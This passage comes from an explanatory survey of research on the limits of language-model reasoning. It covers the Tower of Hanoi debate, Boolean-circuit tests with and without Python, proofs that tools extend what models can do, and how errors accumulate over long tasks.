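The temperature test rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a steady rate of mistakes, because the most probable token can also be wrong. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake around move 100 on average, however many disks there are. That matches the ten-disk attempts but fits less well with Claude's 12-disk attempts, which went wrong before move 50.

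### A program in place of the list

Lawsen also changed the question. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to solve 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves. He reports "very high accuracy" with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but gives no percentage, and he says he couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result. The claim is easy to believe because the program is so short. In Python it could be:

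```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The two inner calls move the smaller disks out of the way and then back on top, exactly as in the formula for $T(N)$.

Lawsen takes these programs as evidence that the models' reasoning is intact. His result shows that a model can correctly describe a solution at a size where it could not list the moves. But `hanoi(3, 0, 2, 1)` and `hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)` differ by one number, so asking for 15 disks makes his test no harder than asking for three. The program is also a standard exercise that Shojaee and colleagues think models have probably seen in training, so the test can't show whether a model worked it out or reproduced it from memory.

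Other researchers gave the models tools. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), by Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan of the drug company Pfizer, attributes much of the collapse to the test's restrictions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the models in their experiments solved harder puzzles when they had tools. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave three reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for intermediate work. With these tools, the reasoning models outperformed the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, including the easy and very hard puzzles where Apple had found no advantage.

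That comparison is between two kinds of model that both have tools. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested the same models with and without code execution on a benchmark that generates fresh problems and leaves out any whose solution would not fit in the model's output. The hardest of its three sets has ten kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and logic puzzles. Scores on that set were, in per cent:

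| Model | Without tools | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 56.4 |

Every model gained at least 14 points, and the weakest gained the most. GPT-5 still missed a third of the problems, even though ordinary solver software can handle them and the benchmark uses such software to find the valid answers. As with PAL, a model can write code that runs but solves the wrong problem. Small models had trouble using tools. Srivastava and colleagues report that a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used its tools successfully 41.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5.

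Shojaee and colleagues left tools out on purpose. They compare their test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Software could supply the answers, but the teacher already has them and wants to find out what the students understand. They argue that tools raise a system's scores without improving its reasoning. They make an exception for problems that no well-known program solves, where a model would have to devise one.

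### A random circuit to reconstruct

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a test closer to that exception. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The model has to work out part of a randomly generated Boolean circuit, a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1:

$$f(a,v)=a_1M_1(v)\oplus a_2M_2(v)\oplus\dots\oplus a_nM_n(v)$$

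Each $a_j$ turns one term on or off. Each $M_j$ is the product of a few data bits from $v$, so it equals 1 only if all of those bits are 1. The operation $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. This is addition in GF(2), a number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

At depth $g$, the model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs, and has to find the next term. In every row, the next term's switch is on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are set at random.

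Here is a small version with four data bits, two of them in each term. The known terms are $a_1v_1v_2$ and $a_2v_2v_3$, and the third is $a_3$ times two unknown data bits. The table omits $a_3$ because it is 1 in every row.

| Row | $a_1a_2$ | $v_1v_2v_3v_4$ | Output | Known terms give | Left for the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 01 | 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 1110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
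| D | 01 | 0111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In row A, the first switch is on and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 1, so the known terms contribute 1. The output is 0, so the new term must also be 1 to cancel it. In row C, the known terms are both 1 and cancel each other. The new term is 1 in rows A and B, and the only data bits that are 1 in both rows are $v_1$ and $v_4$. The missing term is $a_3v_1v_4$.

A solver that ignored the known terms would look at the rows with an output of 1, B and D, and choose $v_3v_4$. That answer is wrong even though it fits all four outputs.

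In the actual test, each term uses three of 12 data bits. There are 220 ways to choose three, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time. Koplow and colleagues also prove that the outputs alone reveal very little. If $m$ known terms are switched on in a row, the chance that the row's output equals the new term's value differs from one half by only

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|1-2\rho|^m$$

for a solver that doesn't know those terms. Here $\rho$ is the chance that a randomly chosen term's data bits are all 1. The researchers keep $\rho$ as close to one half as they can, and with 12 data bits that means setting ten of them to 1, for a $\rho$ of 120/220. Two active terms then leave an advantage of just 0.4 percentage points. The proof covers one row at a time, so patterns across several rows could still give something away. The researchers checked this with simulated solvers that lacked part of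 the information, and all of them failed from depth 31 onwards.

Recalling an answer from training is very unlikely. At depth 15 there are already about $10^{35}$ possible sequences of known terms.

### Accuracy with and without code

The researchers first tested Qwen3 reasoning models and ordinary "instruct" models, each with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They used 500 problems at each of six depths from 0 to 31. Without tools, the smaller instruct model did no better than guessing at any depth. The larger reasoning model did well on shallow problems but was close to chance by depth 31.

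The models then got a Python sandbox and up to ten rounds of writing and running code. The larger reasoning model became almost perfect at the greater depths, and the smaller one stayed highly accurate. Both instruct models also improved, although their accuracy still fell with depth. At depth 127, the larger reasoning model often needed only one program, while the smaller one usually had to run and correct its code several times.

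Longer outputs alone do not explain the extra accuracy. At depth 31, tools raised average token use by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with Python than without it.

Koplow and colleagues also tested two much stronger models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Depth | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
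|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests with code at depth 255 failed because the provider's server was overloaded. Counting them as wrong would lower Sol's score from 96% to 88%. The results don't show where accuracy starts to fall, because there were only ten requests per condition at depth 15 and none between depths 15 and 127. But the gap at the two larger depths is far too big to be due to chance.

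Extra depth, like extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi, requires more work but no new ideas. At depth 255, about half of the known terms are switched on in each of the 32 rows. A model solving the problem by hand must evaluate roughly 4,000 terms, and one mistake in a row reverses what it infers from that row. A program can do all of this work in a short loop.

To estimate how much of this work the Qwen3 models did, the researchers compared each model's accuracy with that of an ideal solver that could see only some of the known terms. For the 30-billion-parameter models without tools, each additional known term counted for only as much as 0.71 to 0.85 of a term would for the ideal solver, so they fell further behind as depth increased. With tools, the figure was close to 1 for all four models.

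### The program without the interpreter

Access to Python might help for reasons other than running code. Writing a program could lead a model to a better method, and extra rounds give it more chances to correct itself. Koplow and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate these effects.

The two Qwen3 reasoning models first solved a problem at depth 31 with Python. The researchers kept the whole exchange in the context, including the successful program and its output. They then supplied new rows for the next term, told the model that it could no longer run code, and let it answer and then revise three times. The smaller model got 0.2% of its first answers right and 0% after revising. The larger one stayed at 0.4%. Both models scored about what guessing would give.

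This resembles what happened when Shojaee and colleagues put the Tower of Hanoi procedure in the prompt. In both experiments the model had a correct method but failed to carry it out. The critics are right that an interpreter can remove this failure, but without one the model still has the weakness the Apple team described. The two sides still disagree about whether carrying out thousands of exact steps should count as reasoning, and another puzzle experiment can't settle that.

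The control included only small models, and a frontier model might make better use of a program it can't run. The history of tool calls may also have lowered accuracy, much as training on Python examples made Cheng and colleagues' small model worse at working without tools. But the Qwen3 models were already near chance at this depth without that history, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

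Because the circuits are random, models are unlikely to have recalled the answers, but they may have recalled the method. Cancelling known terms is ordinary algebra, and a program can find the missing term by testing all 220 possibilities against the 32 rows. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems where the hard part is deciding what to compute, and even less about work such as judging a legal argument, where no short program gives the answer.

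Each question also supplied the correct earlier terms and asked for only one more, whereas recovering a whole circuit would require getting every term right. If Opus 4.8 succeeded 98% of the time at each step, as it did at the two larger depths, it would recover all 255 terms in only about 0.6% of attempts, unless something caught the errors along the way. The true rate could easily be higher than in these small samples, but even at 99.5% per step, it would recover them all only 28% of the time.

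## August to October 2025: proofs that tools enlarge what a model can do

The Boolean-circuit results come from particular models, and a larger or better trained model might not need Python. Between August and October 2025, three teams published proofs that even such a model would have some limits without tools. Each proof concerns a fixed resource, such as the number of tokens a model can write, its working memory, or the parameters that hold its knowledge.

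### Answers that a model could only guess

The paper in which Lin and Xu trained a model to call Python sooner also contains two theorems, which build on an earlier result about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a model has no chance of writing a particular correct solution, that solution never appears among its attempts, so training can't reward it. Lin and Xu argue that tools remove this limit.

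Let a trajectory $y$ be everything in one attempt at a problem $x$, including any tool calls and their results. The support of a model $p$ is the set of trajectories it has any chance of producing:

$$\text{supp}(p)=\{y: p(y\mid x)>0\}$$

This set is too large to be useful. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any text is in its support, including a perfect proof written by luck. The empirical support is stricter and keeps only trajectories whose probability reaches some threshold $\varepsilon$:

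$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{y: p(y\mid x)\geq\varepsilon\}$$

The first theorem is about a model's empirical support, which is the set of trajectories it generates with probability above a given threshold. For some threshold and some family of problems, the support of a model with a tool contains all the trajectories in a text-only model's support and at least one more.

To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography. It responds to each new input with a random string of $m$ bits, and gives the same string if the input comes up again. A model with access to the box can look the string up. A model without access can only guess, and each guess is right with probability $2^{-m}$. If $q$ is the text-only model and $p$ is the same model with the tool, a correct trajectory $y^*$ that contains the string has probability

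$$q(y^*\mid x)=p(y^*\mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

With $m=20$, a guess succeeds about once in a million tries, and even 256 guesses have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the right string. Any threshold between the probabilities of $y^*$ under $p$ and under $q$ puts $y^*$ in the empirical support of $p$ but not of $q$.

The other half of the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can write anything a text-only model can, by never calling the tool. This shows that each trajectory keeps a nonzero probability, but the theorem needs a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain solution 2% of the time. With access to Python, the model calls it on half its attempts and so writes that solution only 1% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5%, giving the model Python has removed the solution from its empirical support.

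The gap closes if the two systems have the same weights and prompts, and differ only in that software fills in the tool's results for one of them. To produce a trajectory that contains the true results, the text-only model has to guess them, while the other model is certain to receive them. The trajectory is therefore at least as likely with the tool as without it, whatever the threshold. The tool removes only trajectories with invented results.

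Real systems rarely meet this condition, because describing a tool changes the prompt and training with the tool changes the weights. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3 models, for example, lost accuracy when offered Python.

The random oracle also represents calculation poorly. Lin and Xu present it as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a string that looks random. But SHA-256 follows a published procedure, so a language model could in principle work through it in text, although one slip would ruin the result. Likewise, a random guess at a sixteen-digit product has about a one in $10^{16}$ chance of being right, but a model doing long multiplication has a much better chance.

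The argument works better for information the model doesn't have and can't work out by reasoning, such as today's exchange rate or the contents of a private file. An appendix extends the argument to search, on the grounds that the less predictable the returned text is, the less likely a model is to reproduce it without searching.

### Short programs and long written calculations

The second theorem deals with calculations that a model could do in text if it had enough tokens. Lin and Xu group trajectories by strategy, meaning the algorithm they use to solve the problem. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of $B$ tokens if at least one trajectory that uses it has a probability above zero and takes no more than $B$ tokens. This count includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and everything that passes to and from the tool.

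Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to $N$. In Python this takes a couple of lines:

```python
for i in range(N):
    check(i)
```

The program is about the same length whether $N$ is a hundred or ten million. Without Python, the model has to write out every check in text. At ten tokens per check, a 16,384-token answer has room for about 1,600 checks. So for any token budget, when $N$ is large enough, the model can use this strategy only with Python.

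The proof fixes the token budget first and then chooses a problem size for which the tool helps, which is valid. Lin and Xu's wording of the theorem reverses that order, so it claims that there is a single problem size for which the tool helps under any budget. That is false, because ten million checks at ten tokens each would fit in a budget of 100 million tokens. They presumably meant the order used in the proof, since they write the size as $n_B$. But even the corrected theorem can't show that a particular problem needs a tool, because a large enough budget removes the tool's advantage on any problem of fixed size.

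The saving also depends on keeping large inputs and outputs out of the model's context. In one of the paper's examples, Python solves a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single short command. The system has a million coefficients, which would use up the token budget before the model wrote anything if they were in the prompt, so Python helps only if they are in a file or follow from a formula. Similarly, a short program can print all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the model would use about as many tokens reading them back as writing them itself.

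Feasible support applies to strategies, so a problem can still have an easy answer when one strategy is out of reach. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one by one would take far too many tokens, but the formula $N(N+1)/2$ gives the sum, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line. The theorem also does not account for how long a program runs. A few lines of Python can describe a search through every subset of 100 objects, but there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to search in practice.

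### 256 attempts at each problem

Lin and Xu then tested whether Python lets a real model solve problems that it would otherwise miss even after many attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 maths problems and measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts. Their largest test, Omni-MATH-512, consists of the 512 hardest problems that software could grade reliably from an olympiad collection. The table gives pass@k in per cent.

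| Attempts ($k$) | Omni-MATH-512, Python | Omni-MATH-512, text only | AIME 2025, Python | AIME 2025, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 68.4 | 51.8 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 51.5 | 87.9 | 72.6 |
| 64 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 86.7 |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved as many problems in eight attempts as the text-only model did in 256. After 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems (79 of 512) had been solved only with Python and 1.8% (9 problems) only without it, so in practice adding a tool can also lose a few problems. On AIME 2025, the final totals were 29 questions solved with Python and 26 without it.

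It is less clear how much of the gap comes from Python. Lin and Xu trained a second version of Qwen3-8B without Python, which would have been a fair comparison. But on their pass@k chart, they label the model with tools "TIR (RL trained)" and the text-only model "Qwen3 8B", which suggests that the text-only model is the original. If so, the gap combines the effects of Python and reinforcement learning.

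Training alone probably does not explain the result at 256 attempts. In earlier text-only experiments that Lin and Xu cite, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt, but with many attempts the original model caught up with or overtook the trained one. ReTool's comparison, in which both versions had reinforcement learning, also found a large benefit from Python. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Python helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may also have widened the gap, since written calculations use more tokens than code does.

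Python also helped on problems that don't call for heavy computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each problem with an outline of its solution and rate the problem from 1 (computation can't solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). Python helped most on problems rated 4 or above, but on those rated 2.5 or below, the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts.

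Lin and Xu conclude that the model uses Python for more than calculation. In one example, it has to count the pairs $(m,n)$, up to 100 each, for which a certain polygon with $m$ sides of one length and $n$ of another fits inside a circle. The model works out an equation for the angles itself, then chooses to have Python check all 10,000 pairs, an approach that would have been infeasible in text.

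Another example shows why those 9 points are hard to interpret. The problem asks for the largest $\lambda$ such that, for any positive $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, at least one of two cubic equations has a root $a+bi$ with $|b|\geq\lambda|a|$. The model finds $\sqrt{3}$ in a simple case, has Python compute roots for a few others, and then argues that every non-real root has $|b|/|a|$ of at least $\sqrt{3}$. The final answer is correct. Lin and Xu describe the last step as a move towards a rigorous proof, but the argument is wrong. The equation

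$$z^3+3z^2+4z+2=0$$

has the required form and has the roots $-1\pm i$, for which the ratio is 1.

The software graded only final answers, so it would mark this attempt correct. Some of Python's benefit on abstract problems may therefore come from numerical experiments that help a model find the right answer without working out why it is right.

### Fixed memory and growing answers

Lin and Xu also sketch an argument that an algorithm needing more writable memory than the context can hold becomes possible if a tool provides the memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for state space models, an alternative to the transformer design used in most large language models.

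A transformer keeps a stored record of every token in its context and can consult all of them when predicting the next one. A state space model, such as Mamba, compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. After each token $x$, a rule $u$ updates the state, and a second rule $r$ gives the probabilities for the next output $y$:

$$s_t=u(s_{t-1},x_{t-1}),\qquad y_t\sim r(s_t)$$

This way, processing long texts takes much less compute, because the work per token stays constant instead of growing with the length of the text as it does in a transformer.

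The drawback appears on tasks where the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get larger, such as addition, sorting, or fixing bugs in increasingly long code. Malach and colleagues prove that any model with a fixed-size state eventually fails on such tasks, even with a chain of thought of any length or a single tool call.

The proof works by counting the answers a model can give. The model's whole answer depends on its state just before the answer begins. Without random sampling, each state leads to only one answer, so the model can't give more distinct answers than it has states.

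A model with 20 bits of memory can be in 1,048,576 different states, which limits how well it can repeat back a random string of digits. There are a million possible six-digit strings, so it could have a state for each. There are ten million seven-digit strings, so it can get at most about 10.5% of them right. With eight digits, the limit is about 1%. Random sampling doesn't raise these limits, because the model can do no better in each state than give the most likely answer.

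Let $N_\alpha(n)$ be the size of the smallest set of answers that covers a share $\alpha$ of the problems of size $n$. Once $N_\alpha(n)$ exceeds the number of states, the model's error rate is at least $1-\alpha$.

A chain of thought doesn't help because the model can't reread it, and the thoughts enter the same fixed-size state as everything else. The result of a single tool call also has to fit in that state before the model can start to answer. PAL would avoid this problem because the model never has to copy Python's output.

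For a real model, the limit is very high. A model with a million bits of memory would have about $10^{301{,}030}$ possible states, so this argument alone would not rule out perfect addition of 300,000-digit numbers. If such a model fails at ten digits, it is probably because it has not learned the method.

### From five digits to a thousand

The limit disappears if the model can call a memory tool any number of times, including while it writes the answer. Malach and colleagues give the model a tool with four commands: read the current symbol, replace it, move one place left, and move one place right. These are the basic operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a small set of rules and an unlimited tape. The tool serves as the tape, so the model only has to keep track of which rule comes next.

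They prove that a simple learning procedure can then solve any computable task of this kind at any length, given the right training examples. The procedure memorises which action follows each combination of rule state and symbol. The number of combinations is finite, and longer problems mostly repeat the ones in shorter problems.

Addition shows how this works. For $47+85$, in simplified form, the model does the following:

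| Digits read through the tool | Carry from the last step | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 0 | 2, carry 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 3, carry 1 |
| None left | 1 | 1 |

It then reads the digits back in reverse order to get 132. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, which makes 200 combinations, plus a few for when one number is shorter than the other. Five-digit examples can cover all of them, and a 1,000-digit sum uses the same combinations many more times.

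Malach and colleagues trained several small models on step-by-step examples of adding numbers with up to five digits. The memory tool let a model place pointers in the text, move them and read the digit at each one. Anything the model wrote as a thought or an answer went into the same memory. Mamba and an older fixed-memory design called an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers, the largest size tested, with perfect accuracy. An attempt counted as correct only if every step matched the intended procedure.

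Other versions of the addition experiment tested which part of the setup mattered. Mamba learned five-digit addition perfectly when it wrote the answer directly or made a single call to a calculator, but neither method worked for much longer numbers. The calculator didn't solve the problem because the model had to copy both numbers into the call. When the researchers kept the step-by-step examples but made Mamba predict what the memory tool would return, the model did badly even on short sums.

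The table compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size, on other tasks. Each result is the model's accuracy at the largest problem size where it still scored above roughly 5%.

| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
| Multiply by a number of up to two digits | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 12% at 14 digits |
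| Evaluate a network of logical statements | 10 statements | 98% at 1,000 statements | 5% at 1,000 statements |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks |

The Tower of Hanoi result is the best of ten training runs, whose results varied widely. A 12-disk solution in this format takes more than 385,000 tokens, all of which must be correct.

These experiments show that a model can learn to carry out an algorithm, but not that it can discover one. For all the tasks in the table, the researchers already knew the procedure and wrote software to generate perfect examples of it. The theorem also assumes that such examples are available. Its learning procedure is closer to a lookup table than to how developers train neural networks. Malach and colleagues expect similar results for more standard training but do not prove them.

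A coding experiment relied less on hand-written procedures. The models had to repair programs in which a variable failed to reach the function that needed it, and one set of training examples came from an existing coding agent. The programs used in training had up to 16 functions. The transformer did better on small programs, fixing over 90% of them after learning from the coding agent. Mamba did better on larger programs when it had learned from agents that ran the code, fixed a few files and ran it again. When it had learned from an agent that read all the files at once and then wrote every fix, Mamba also failed on large programs.

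### Why the theorem does not cover ordinary transformers

Most of the models described so far are transformers, and the fixed-memory theorem does not apply to standard transformers. A transformer's memory grows with every token it reads or writes, so it can use its chain of thought as a scratchpad. According to earlier theoretical work that Malach and colleagues cite, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can in principle solve any tractable problem.

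The transformers in these experiments had room to store the longer problems. They therefore failed because they had not learned a procedure that worked beyond the lengths they were trained on. They were small models trained on narrow data, so the result gives little indication of how a large commercial model would do with the same tool.

Limited context windows make the theorem somewhat more relevant to practice. Malach and colleagues point out that a transformer counts as a fixed-memory model if each layer can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens. The same reasoning should apply to any system that discards or compacts old text to keep working once its context is full, because its memory, though very large, can no longer grow. A file that the model can reread as often as necessary would then serve as the memory tool.

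### Facts stored in parameters and facts looked up

The weights have a limit too, as Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, show with another counting argument. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. To be able to learn any possible database of facts, it needs a different setting for each one. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal{V}_a$ the set of possible values for attribute $a$, this requires

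$$P\geq\frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a|$$

Houliston and colleagues' experiments use invented people, each with one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing these details takes about 31.2 bits per person, the sum of the base-2 logarithms of those four numbers. They cite evidence that language models store around two bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, a million people would take about 15.6 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model could hold the details of more than 500 million people if it stored nothing else. A model's size therefore does limit how many facts it can store, but the limit is high and matters most for large collections of arbitrary details, such as a company's customer records.

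The bound is a worst case because it allows every combination of facts. Real facts are often related, and a model can save space by learning the pattern. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, suggests that there is little room for improvement when facts are unrelated. The group built fact-storing network layers whose parameter count grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum.

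Looking facts up avoids the limit on parameters. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight blocks (its repeated groups of layers) can answer questions about a database of any size. The number of parameters it needs grows with the square of the number of attributes but does not depend on the number of people or values. The proof constructs a model that recognises the attribute from the wording of the question, writes the matching start of a query, copies the name from the question, and copies the value that the database returns. Copying works for any name, so the model doesn't need to have encountered the person before.

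The database must now store the facts. The proof also assumes that the database is correct and that every question follows a fixed template containing the exact name. It would not cover "Who was the chemist my aunt worked for?", where most of the difficulty is in working out what to look up. The proof shows only that a suitable model exists, not whether training would produce one.

In a small experiment, training did find one. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, some to memorise the facts and others to query a database. They looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of the facts. Memorising took about eight extra parameters per fact, or roughly one bit per parameter. With the database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

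Below that point, the models with database access memorised their training data and did poorly when given a new database. Above it, they wrote queries that worked on new databases too. A small set of examples was apparently easier to memorise than to generalise from. The paper's later title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, is more precise, because the results concern how storage grows rather than the benefits of tools in general.

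The team also fine-tuned Llama 3 and SmolLM models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, a set of slides about the paper, Odonnat (2026) reports that memorising new facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Learning to query the database took far fewer training steps and left those scores almost unchanged.

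Learning to use a tool can make a model worse at working without it, as Cheng and colleagues found when their small model learned to use Python for maths. Python replaced written reasoning that the model could already do, whereas a database query replaces a fact that the model would otherwise have to memorise. HellaSwag involves no long calculations, so its scores would probably not show this loss.

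## How errors accumulate over long tasks, and what tools change

A model can fail at a long task that is well within the limits these proofs describe, because one wrong step may ruin the result. Estimates of how soon a model will fail usually start from step accuracy, the probability that it carries out a single step correctly.

### From 69 steps to 693

Suppose a model has the same step accuracy $p$ throughout a task, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ gives the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

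$$t=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of about 69 steps half the time, because $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99\approx 69$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that length rises to $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.999\approx 693$ steps. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

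| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time. Requiring eight successes in a row, as pass^8 does, lowers the success rate as much as making the task eight times as long.

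Suppose a check on each step catches and repairs nine in ten of the 99% model's errors. The model makes mistakes as often as before, but the share of steps that stay wrong falls from 1% to 0.1%, so it now completes a 693-step task half the time. In general, repairing a share $c$ of the errors multiplies the task length the model can complete half the time by about $1/(1-c)$. A check that repairs only half of the errors doubles that length, to about 138 steps.

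Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to reach the more hopeful conclusion that if small gains in step accuracy produce large gains in the length of tasks a model can complete, benchmarks made of short questions will make progress look slower than it is.

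### Adding up numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions hold. To measure only execution, meaning how well a model carries out a plan, they supplied the plan and all the knowledge the model needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (37) and the second is "chair" (−12), the correct totals are 37 and then 25.

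The researchers gave this task to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could do a single step nearly as well.

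Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early error did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. The length of 15 steps therefore did not come from a constant step accuracy, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5% would give the same length.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

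The context gets longer with every turn, which could explain the decline by itself, but it also fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. As the researchers added more errors to the history, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after a list of wrong totals, the plausible next entry may be another wrong total. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

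Qwen3 models with thinking enabled resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

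Hiding all but the most recent turns helped models without thinking. This works here because the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail on a task where an early detail matters later. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped less. It helped Gemma 3 at first but used up the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

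The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in other people's records of failed agent runs. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it (for example, the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake). These estimates depend on their interpretation of the records, since it is often unclear which step in a realistic task was wrong.

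In another test, models received a long list of words at once and had to give the final total in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model, 2025 | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.99% and Claude's to 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points makes GPT-5's list five times as long as Claude's. These models all wrote a chain of thought. Without one, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers.

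The 2025 scores are old, but *Think Fast* (2026) confirms how much written reasoning matters. It estimates that frontier models answering without a chain of thought succeed half the time on problems that take people a little over three minutes.

### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

If errors lead to more errors, $p^t$ is too optimistic. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that grows with the number of steps $d$:

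$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+\gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast it grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier output well. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 54 steps, compared with 69 if the rate stays at 1%.

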